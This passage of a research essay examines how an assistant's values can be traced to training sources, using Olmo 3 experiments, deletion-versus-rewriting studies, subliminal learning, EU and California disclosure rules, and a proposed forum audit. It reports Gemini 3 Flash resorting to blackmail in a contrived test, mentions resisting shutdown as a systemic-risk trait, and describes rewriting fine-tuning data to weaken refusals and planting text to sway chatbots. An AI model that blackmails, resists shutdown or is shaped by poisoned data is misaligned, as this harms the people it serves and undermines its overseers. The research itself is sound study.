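The control was easier than the main experiment in several ways. All the risky examples came from one dataset, and a reader could usually recognise one at a glance. The methods could delete half the data, enough to remove the whole source, while the main experiment deleted at most a quarter. The model also could not learn the trait from the remaining conversations, whereas thousands of ordinary replies in the main experiment could support a habit of presenting both sides. Narrow training also tends to leave unusually clear traces in a model's activations, which would help methods that detect shifts in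 them.

The control shows that the judge and the probe can find a concentrated source of a trait, and that deleting that source removes the trait. A forum's influence on an assistant would resemble the control only if hardly any other text supported the value the forum supplied.

### Three explanations for the failure

Every example may teach a little of the trait, so no small group matters much. The model may already have had the trait, and any training as an assistant may bring it out. Or the scores may be wrong, so the examples responsible stayed in the data. All three explanations predict that deleting the top-ranked examples will reduce the trait no more than deleting random ones, but their predictions differ on other tests.

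| Explanation | Training only on code | The model before fine-tuning | Deleting examples found without scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every example teaches a little | Produces the trait, if code examples carry it too | Lacks the trait | Has little effect |
| The model already had the trait | Produces the trait | Shows the trait when it acts as an assistant | Has little effect |
| The scores are wrong | Doesn't produce the trait, unless the responsible examples are about code | Lacks the trait | Removes the trait |

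Rosser and Lee trained one model only on coding problems and another only on reasoning and science problems. All the traits except refusal became more common, although bold text and reassurance about feelings increased less than with the full data. A few political examples that the scores missed are an unlikely explanation for a model learning to lean liberal from coding problems. Either the coding examples carry faint signs of the trait or the model already had it.

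Only 14.5% of the midtrained model's answers were usable replies from an assistant, which makes it difficult to test whether the model already had the traits. Rosser and Lee tried starting its reasoning with "Okay," and, separately, counting only its usable answers. Both brought its scores closer to those of the fine-tuned model, and for some traits the difference disappeared. Clear gaps remained for bold text, reassurance and refusal, which were also the three traits that training on code had produced least.

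They also took replies from the published Olmo 3, cut them off just before a trait appeared, and had the midtrained model continue them. It usually showed the trait, except when the trait was reassurance or refusal. This is weaker evidence because the opening of a reply can lead into the trait. For example, almost any model would present a second side after a paragraph that begins "on the one hand".

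Bold text can be used to test the third explanation because it is easy to find by searching for the asterisks that mark it. Rosser and Lee removed these asterisks from the training data, and the share of answers with bold text didn't fall. But a reader who attempted a quick replication with Claude's help found that removing bold from the right examples did reduce it. The reader thought the original test had changed only the coding data. In the replication, the model already used bold in 69% of its answers before fine-tuning, whereas Rosser and Lee had found a rise from 29% to 96%. The reader also used different questions and warned that the replication might contain subtle errors. Until someone settles the disagreement, the bold result is poor evidence for any of the explanations.

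Rosser and Lee think that fine-tuning brought out most of the traits and taught only a few, such as refusal. The evidence supports the view that fine-tuning brought out the habit of presenting both sides, though it doesn't rule out that faint signals in every example taught it. Refusal is the clearest case of a taught trait, which fits the rise in safety-related values that Sun and colleagues found during Olmo's fine-tuning. Reassurance is harder to classify. The midtrained model seldom offered it, so fine-tuning seems to have taught it, yet deleting the examples most likely to have done so didn't remove it.

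Even if a trait was already in the model, it needn't have come from an online community. Olmo 3's midtraining data included Tülu 3, an instruction dataset that the developers later reused for fine-tuning. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated some tests on the version of Olmo 3 that had only been through pretraining. They had to fine-tune it for four times as long, after which it showed mostly the same traits. Deleting the traced data now worked somewhat better, especially for reassurance, and training only on code produced less of the assistant's character than before. So some of what the midtrained model already had probably came from midtraining. The pretrained model gave a usable answer only 0.6% of the time, so it is nearly impossible to check which traits came from web text.

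Filtering pretraining data can work well for removing knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) found that filtering out medical text was highly effective at removing medical abilities, and more so in larger models. Removing individual tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole documents. An assistant's manner may be harder to filter out, because a model can apparently acquire it even from coding problems, which couldn't teach it medicine. The model Tice and colleagues trained with little text about AI is an intermediate case, since removing a whole subject did change its choices.

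### Replacing text instead of deleting it

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (June 2026) compares finished Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. The two groups scored similarly on safety tests, so reinforcement learning probably isn't the main source of the traits those tests measure. The comparison doesn't show how much pretraining and fine-tuning each contributed.

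Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) describes a way to test whether a trait comes from the particular replies used in fine-tuning or from assistant training in general. Gemini 3 Flash has two traits that Olmo 3 lacks. It can doubt that the year is 2026 when asked to summarise documents from that year, and it sometimes resorts to blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data, changing only which model had written the replies. Both traits appeared with replies from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They largely didn't appear with Olmo's original replies, or with replies from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. These two traits therefore depend on the fine-tuning replies, and training the model as an assistant isn't enough to produce them.

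The researchers then changed the replies to small groups of prompts. They picked the 734 prompts where a reply mentioned a date to study doubts about the date, and the 540 where a reply involved role-play to study blackmail. Using Gemini's replies for the chosen group and Olmo's for the other prompts produced the trait, and the reverse prevented it. But when they deleted the group and kept Gemini's replies to everything else, the trait hardly changed.

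To see how a trait can survive deletion, suppose a model learns how cautious to be from the average of ten replies about money, all equally cautious. Deleting five leaves the average unchanged, but replacing five with generous replies moves it halfway toward generosity. Gemini probably learned each trait from milder or related forms of it in the replies that remained after the obvious examples were removed. Google DeepMind isn't sure whether the model inferred a whole character from those replies, as the persona selection view would predict, or generalised from them in a more ordinary way.

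Some traits can also have several sources, each enough to produce the trait on its own. Gemini's replies to just 89 prompts that either model had refused made blackmail more common when the rest of the data came from Olmo. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, became less common when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, but it barely depended on which model wrote the replies.

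Bhalla and colleagues had a similar problem with preference data. They deleted examples of questionable fan fiction by searching for patterns in the text, but preference training still made the model somewhat more likely to write such fiction. They suggest that other, correlated examples reinforced this behavior.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared deleting and replacing the same fine-tuning examples. They studied how often four open models declined to answer questions that have no reliable answer, such as when AI will take over the world. Using EK-FAC, they picked the 2.5% of examples that should strengthen this behaviour most, and the 2.5% that should weaken it most. One example in the first group asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the reply says that a fictional character doesn't have one.

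Deleting the supporting examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting their replies changed the behaviour reliably in both directions, and usually by more than rewriting random examples did. The smallest model, OLMo 2 1B, originally declined 35% of unanswerable questions. It declined 43% when the researchers rewrote the supporting examples and 39% when they rewrote random ones.

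In a comparison on OLMo 2 1B, rewriting examples chosen by influence had larger and longer-lasting effects than rewriting examples chosen by other methods, including gradient similarity and a probe. The influence scores had located examples that could change the behaviour, even though deleting them changed little, so a failed deletion does not necessarily mean the scores are wrong.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives its safety score, from 0 to 1, on harmful requests designed to get around safeguards. Without any changes, the model scored 0.79.

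| Change to 2.5% of the examples | Examples that should support refusal most | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Given double weight | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Rewritten to refuse | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.33 | 0.35 |

Rewriting the replies to comply had a very large effect, but the choice of which examples to rewrite made almost no difference on this test. The choice mattered on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with scores of 0.42 for the selected examples and 0.63 for random ones. Rewriting replies to refuse also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

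Replacement is a poor test of where a trait came from because the new text can itself change the trait. Rewriting the random examples to show compliance cut the safety score by more than half, but deleting them had little effect, so they weren't the source of the model's refusals.

Rewriting the family-advice forum's threads would show what the assistant would be like if the members had given different advice. This could change the assistant a lot even if deleting the threads has no effect. A developer who wants to change a value may therefore prefer rewriting, but it can't be used instead of deletion to measure what the forum contributed.

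### Traits carried by unrelated text

Deleting the examples that express a trait won't remove it if other examples pass it on without expressing it. In subliminal learning, for example, a preference passes from one model to another through sequences of numbers. After training on numbers from a model told to be obsessed with cats, a second model may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favourite animal. Researchers have found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and have also shown it in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

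It isn't clear how general subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that it results from LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't easily check whether this explains the GPT results. If that's right, subliminal learning may be less of a concern in pretraining, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. Rosser and Lee also used LoRA, so full fine-tuning might give different results for their traits too.

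*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the effect to models that process images. Preferences for animals and faces passed from one model to another through numbers from an unrelated visual task. The effect's strength varied with the animal, the model and how the first model generated the numbers. It was largest for a preference for pandas in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, where it grew with the number of training examples.

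Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the Gemini results, because it normally requires both models to have the same starting parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't. The traits also didn't transfer in a simple way. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies expressed doubt about the date less often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but resorted to blackmail more often. Even so, in some experiments a preference has persisted after researchers removed every example that seemed likely to convey it.

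People might pass on their views in a similar way. Members of a cautious forum could write about recipes and television in a way that makes a model more cautious about money. People who rate chatbot replies could also influence a model through their choices alone. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of such choices. A neutral model writes pairs of number sequences, a judge told to love a particular animal picks one from each pair, and the neutral model then trains on the picks. Any preference for the animal that the trained model gains must come from the judge's choices, because the judge wrote none of the text.

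Researchers have tried a similar test with people from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. For each country, they took about 600 pairs of chatbot replies that people there had rated during everyday conversations, excluding those about values or politics. They trained a copy of Qwen 2.5 0.5B on each country's preferences and compared each copy's answers to survey questions with the answers of people in all four countries.

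There was no reliable sign that any copy moved toward the opinions of its own country. The American and British copies matched their own countries slightly better than the others, while the Chilean and Mexican copies matched theirs slightly worse, and all four differences could be due to chance. Every copy was closest to American and British opinion, probably because of what the model had learned before this training.

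The American and British copies differed slightly in style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks, but only three of 22 features differed reliably. A classifier using all 22 identified which of these two copies had written a text 52.7% of the time, which is indistinguishable from guessing.

This test used a very small model and few ratings, so it can't rule out a weak effect. A test closer to the forum case would train one model on the family-advice forum's threads about recipes and television and another on a less cautious forum's threads about the same subjects, then ask both about lending money to a brother.

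## What an audit of value provenance could establish

Suppose a regulator or journalist wants to know whether family-advice forums made an assistant cautious about lending to a brother. They could commission a value provenance audit, an examination meant to establish which sources a model's expressed values came from. The case that such an audit could succeed has five premises:

1. The auditor can see the text the model trained on.
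2. The auditor can tell which community each piece of text came from.
3. The auditor can measure the value stably.
4. A community's attribution score predicts its removal effect.
5. The audit accounts for post-training.

If all of these are true, the auditor can say which communities' text raised or lowered the value, and roughly by how much.

### Testing the premises

An outside auditor can't see the training text of the best-known commercial assistants, and even Olmo 3 learned many of its replies from models whose corpora are private. But an auditor can still report the effect of leaving a forum out of Olmo 3's own corpus, which is well defined whatever those other models trained on. The report just can't present that effect as the forum's whole contribution, because the forum may also have influenced the replies Olmo 3 learned from.

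Sorting pages by web address isn't enough to label communities, because members post elsewhere and quote people they disagree with, and scrapers copy their threads. Even topic and format labels leave gaps. Matlin and colleagues left about 13% of Olmo 3's distinct documents unlabelled because their scheme doesn't suit code, mathematics or reference works. Still, measuring the effect of removing text requires only a clear rule for what to remove, and the finding is then about that text, not its writers' opinions.

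Prompt layout, the task and refusals can all distort a value score. The auditor can avoid much of this distortion by letting models reply freely, measuring refusals separately and asking every model the same questions. Some values will still have unstable scores, and the auditor should drop those before looking at any sources. If the auditor waited until afterwards, it would be too easy to keep whichever values gave an interesting result.

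The premise about attribution scores is the weakest. For pretraining data, the best predictions in one comparison correlated with reference results at less than 0.2, and deleting traced fine-tuning data has mostly failed to remove broad traits. A trait with many sources should survive the loss of one, so the failed deletions don't show that the scores are wrong, but the scores remain unproven. An auditor can avoid relying on this premise by using the scores to choose which communities to test, then retraining to measure their influence.

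Post-training can reverse a source's effect, as it did with 4chan. Attribution methods often rely on an assumption about this. When Matlin and colleagues scored Olmo 3's pretraining text, they replaced the term for fine-tuning's curvature with the identity matrix, which amounts to assuming that fine-tuning doesn't alter how a change made in pretraining carries through to the assistant. Retraining avoids this assumption if every model compared goes through the same post-training.

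For an open model, the argument mostly holds if the auditor uses retraining instead of the scores. It can then support a finding about a few groups of communities that the auditor named in advance, but not a ranking of every community on the web.

### What each level of access allows

The table gives examples of findings an auditor could defend at each level of access, with invented figures.

| Access | Permissible finding | Likely error |
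|---|---|---|
| Chatbot only | "On these questions, the assistant answers more like members of forum A than members of forum B." | Treating a resemblance as a source |
| Weights | "Fine-tuning changed the model in the direction that texts like these would." | Naming one source when many would fit |
| Data and checkpoints | "The corpus has 80,000 pages from this forum, and they score higher for cautious replies than similar forums' pages." | Treating a score as an effect |
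| Means to retrain | "Leaving out these forums lowered the caution score by 0.04 in one-billion-parameter models trained this way." | Extending the result to other models |

An auditor with access only to the chatbot can compare its answers with a community's posts or estimate its broad sources from its style. Occasionally, the auditor can also establish that the model was trained on a community's text. Mansour and Heckel mention earlier attacks that extracted word-for-word training text from models just by querying them. If an assistant with web search turned off reproduced a long, distinctive passage from the family-advice forum, it would very probably have been trained on that passage or a copy, but this would not show that the forum made it cautious.

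With the weights, the auditor can also measure how well the model predicts a forum's text. Low perplexity doesn't prove that the model trained on the text, because some text is easier to predict. Mansour and Heckel trained small models on one web dataset each. The model trained on FineWeb had a perplexity of 34.4 on new FineWeb text but only 29.5 on RedPajama-V2, which it hadn't trained on.

Comparing several models on the same text is fairer. On RedPajama-V2, the model trained on that dataset had the best (lowest) score, 26.7. On another dataset, DolmaCC, the model trained on it had only a small advantage, scoring 31.9 against 32.9 for the models trained on FineWeb and RefinedWeb. Each model was trained only on its own dataset, so a forum that supplied a tiny fraction of a corpus would be much harder to detect.

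#### Recovering fine-tuning data from weights

Developers of open-weight models often release both the pretrained model and the finished assistant. The difference between the two sets of parameters is the total change that post-training made, and an auditor can use it to look for the fine-tuning data. Under the simplest training rule, each example moves the parameters a small step against its gradient, so:

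θ(after) − θ(before) ≈ −η × Σ ∇L(z)

Here η is the step size, and the sum runs over the training examples z. The auditor collects a large pool of candidate texts, computes the gradient of each on the pretrained model, and ranks them by:

score(z) = −∇L(z) · [θ(after) − θ(before)]

A high score means training on the text would move the parameters in roughly the same direction as post-training did. The auditor can then fine-tune the pretrained model on the top-ranked texts and check whether it starts to behave like the assistant.

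This check can succeed with the wrong texts, because different sets of texts can add up to the same change. Suppose a model has two parameters and post-training changed them by (1, 1). One text that pushes them by (1, 1) could produce this change, but so could two texts that push them by (1, 0) and (0, 1). The method also can't find texts that aren't in the pool. If GPT-4.1 wrote the fine-tuning replies and the pool contains only forum pages, the top-ranked forum may just be the one that reads most like GPT-4.1. Preference training and reinforcement learning also change the parameters in ways that don't come from imitating text, which makes the match worse.

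The method should work best after narrow fine-tuning on one kind of text. It is much less likely to work for pretraining, where the change in parameters combines the effects of trillions of tokens and developers may not publish the starting parameters.

#### Using open models as stand-ins

If a developer keeps its data secret, an auditor can search a public corpus or study an open model such as Olmo 3 instead. Because both the data and the models may differ, a finding from Olmo 3 is only a hypothesis about Claude or ChatGPT. An auditor who reported that certain forums made Olmo 3 more cautious would mislead most readers without adding that the forums' effect on ChatGPT had not been tested.

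#### Data, checkpoints and retraining

An auditor with access to the training data can count exactly how many pages came from a forum and how often developers repeated them. The auditor can also test checkpoints to find when a value appeared, which can make some sources unlikely. For example, if the model was already as cautious before midtraining as it is in its final version, text first used in midtraining probably isn't the source of that caution.

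Attribution scores become possible at this level, and comparing them across two sets of questions could make them more informative. Matlin and colleagues separated the questions a model answered correctly from those it got wrong, to distinguish text that supports a skill from text associated with errors. An auditor could likewise separate the questions where the assistant chose caution from those where it chose generosity. A forum that scores equally high for both sets probably taught the model to talk about loans without favouring caution or generosity.

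Only an auditor who can retrain the model can report a forum's effect on it, and should include the size of the models, the share of the text involved and the margin of error. If the effect is too small to detect, the auditor can say that it is probably below a certain size, but not that the forum had no effect.

### What disclosure law provides

Most auditors have only the access that developers choose to give or that the law requires. Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. It covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and one of its stated aims is to help researchers study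 models and their data.

The template requires providers to list the top 10% of domain names scraped by their own crawlers, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. Providers don't have to disclose how much text each domain supplied or the exact mixture of sources. They can report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

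The news service MLex reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* (Bertuzzi, 2025) that it was unclear how to measure the size of the content, or whether the 10% applied separately to text, images and other media. The policy group Open Future (2024) had proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each type of content, which an auditor could have used to see how much each site contributed.

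### Whether domain lists can identify communities

A domain list could show that a model's training data included a forum with its own web address. The family-advice forum, with 100,000 pages, would probably be in the top 10% of domains, because most websites are far smaller. But the template requires only the main part of an address, such as "example.com", so the list couldn't identify communities on large platforms. Every subreddit would appear as reddit.com, including two with opposite views on lending. A domain list also can't show that any community influenced the model's values.

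The lists also have a large gap, because a provider that uses Common Crawl reports it as a public dataset and doesn't have to list the domains inside it. A company that built its web corpus the way Olmo 3's developers did could comply without naming any forums.

In practice, providers have disclosed even less. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Of the five documents they found, the one for the open Apertus models scored highest. By August there were many more, but the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that no provider had named the websites it crawls. Most providers that used Common Crawl also didn't state which version they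 used, so an auditor can't look up which pages it contained.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists categories such as "community and general-interest sites" where the template requires domain names. The summary is more useful on post-training, because it names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic training data. An auditor who found GPT-5.5's manner in GPT-6 Astra would therefore have a documented explanation that doesn't directly involve any forum.

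By early December 2026, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to lack a required one. The lab graded GPT-6 Astra's summary C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, compared with A and A+ for the original Apertus. The best summaries tend to come from developers whose models are already among the easiest to audit.

Some post-training sources might stay hidden even if every provider complied with the template. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* describes a leaked spreadsheet, reportedly from the data-labelling company Surge AI, that lists websites workers should use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Claude. The template requires only a general description of material that people create for a provider, so a provider could comply without disclosing a list like this.

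### What regulators can obtain

The European Commission can see much more than the public. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation covers where the training data came from and how the provider obtained and selected it, according to a copy of the Act's requirements published by DATUREX. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on public summaries, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

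Article 92 allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documentation is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), this may involve access to the weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and potentially everything the provider's employees can use. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

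Such an expert could run any of the tests that need weights. The article on access doesn't mention training data or retraining, though employee-level access or a request for information might cover the data. The purpose of the evaluation is a bigger obstacle, because the Commission could hardly use these powers to find out why an assistant is cautious about family loans. It might use them to trace a trait linked to systemic risk, such as a willingness to resist shutdown. Rules on business secrets could also keep much of the evidence from the public.

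A simpler option for a forum's owner is to ask the provider whether it scraped protected content from the forum's domain and trained on it. The Commission recommends that providers answer such requests from people with a legitimate interest, but answering is voluntary, and the AI Office doesn't check whether specific works were in the data.

California's law requires less detail. The State of California's *Artificial Intelligence Training Data Transparency* (2024), also known as AB 2013, covers generative AI systems released since January 2022 and available to Californians. Developers must post documentation that includes a high-level summary of their datasets. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* lists the datasets' sources, types of content and modifications among the required details, and notes exemptions for security, aircraft and national defence systems. The National Law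 Review points out that the law also covers fine-tuning. But according to Conventus Law, it doesn't define "high-level" and has no compliance mechanism. A developer might therefore satisfy it without naming any online community.

### A feasible audit of an open model

A single forum's effect is probably too small to measure, so a realistic audit would test groups of forums in small models. Suppose the auditor trains n models with a group's text and n without it, and that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s. The standard error of the difference is:

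s × √(2/n)

An effect must be about 2.8 standard errors large for the auditor to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If s is 0.02, ten runs on each side are enough to detect a difference of 0.025 in the caution score. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 250 runs on each side.

The auditor could start by choosing 200 advice forums from Olmo 3's corpus and having people label a sample of posts from each. The auditor would use the labels to sort the forums into eight groups of 25, four that mostly favour caution about lending and four that mostly favour generosity. The auditor would then compute attribution scores on the released Olmo 3 7B and publish a prediction of how the groups will rank before doing any retraining.

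The retrained models would have one billion parameters and train on 100 billion tokens. Each group would supply 0.5% of the text, over 20 times its natural share if its forums are as large as the family-advice forum, to make an effect easier to find. In each of eight test conditions, the auditor would replace one group's text with random pages on the same subjects from other forums, keeping the amount of text and its topics about the same. Two more conditions would replace all the cautious groups together and all the generous groups together, in case removing one group has little effect while similar groups remain.

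A final condition adds generated threads that recommend caution, which also make up 0.5% of the text. It tests whether the audit can detect a source whose direction of influence is known. Every model then gets identical fine-tuning and preference training, and the auditor measures each model's caution before and after that training.

With ten runs of each condition and ten of the unaltered mixture, the audit needs 120 runs. Tice and colleagues give a figure of about $35,000 per model. If cost is proportional to parameters times tokens, each of these smaller models would cost about $900 and all 120 about $110,000, not counting post-training, labelling or generated text.

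The auditor should publish the pass marks before training starts. The ones below are suggestions, and the results are those after post-training.

| Check | Pass mark | If the audit fails the check |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Two people agree on at least 80% of sampled posts | Don't describe the groups as cautious or generous |
| Copied pages | A search finds at least 90% of copies planted in the corpus | Treat measured effects as likely underestimates |
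| Value score | Standard deviation between runs is at most 0.02 | Use more runs, larger models or another value |
| Refusals | Refusal rates differ by less than two percentage points between conditions | Don't attribute the difference to caution |
| Generated threads | Caution rises by at least 0.03 | Don't draw conclusions from a lack of effect elsewhere |
| Replacing forums | Caution changes by at least 0.03, and the 99.5% interval excludes zero | Report the largest effect the interval allows |
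| Attribution scores | Predicted and measured rankings of the eight groups correlate at 0.74 or more | Don't use the scores for untested forums |

The auditor uses a stricter interval than usual for replacing forums because she makes ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, ten ordinary 95% intervals would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. A random ranking of eight groups would reach a correlation of 0.74 or higher about one time in forty.

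Small models might answer questions about brothers and loans too erratically to pass the check on value scores. The auditor can find out by training the ten unaltered models first, for about $9,000.

If replacing the cautious groups lowers the score, the auditor can say that, at this concentration, these forums made small models more cautious than other discussions of the same subjects did. A claim about the forums' natural share would require another test with many more runs. If no replacement has an effect even at more than 20 times the natural share, a large effect at the natural share is unlikely, though still possible, because 4chan's effect on toxicity didn't grow steadily with its share of the text.

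### The harm a wrong answer can do

Even when an audit method is fairly accurate, most of the communities it flags can be ones that had no influence. Suppose 5 out of 200 forums affected a value, and an audit flags 80% of those 5 and 5% of the other 195. It would flag 4 forums correctly and about 10 wrongly.

The members of those ten forums could face hostility over a trait they had nothing to do with. A careless report could name an abuse survivors' forum as the source of an assistant's cruelty, since accounts by abuse survivors ranked high in the search for misaligned personas. A false finding can also draw attention away from the developer, as blaming ChatGPT's goblins on fantasy forums would have done.

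Attribution also gives people a reason to demand that developers remove a group's writing. A campaign against a religious or political minority could cite a high attribution score as evidence that the minority's forum makes assistants dangerous. Removing the forum's text could leave the assistant with the same unwanted value and less knowledge of the minority. Before removing a community's text because of its supposed influence on values, a developer should therefore retrain a model without that text to test whether the values change, and measure what else the model loses.

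Reliable audits would create a different problem, because advertisers and political groups could use a published list of influential forums to decide where to post. Companies already spam Reddit to influence chatbots' answers through web search, and they would have more reason to if they expected training to make the effect last.

Payment could also encourage manipulation. Sindlinger and colleagues mention compensating rights holders as one use of attribution. If developers paid forums by Shapley value, the owner of forum A in the earlier example could earn more by splitting it into two subforums and collecting two of the three equal shares.

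Publishing results only for large groups of forums would reduce the risk to individual communities and make planting text less attractive. It would also make the audit harder for outsiders to check, so independent reviewers would need confidential access to the full results.
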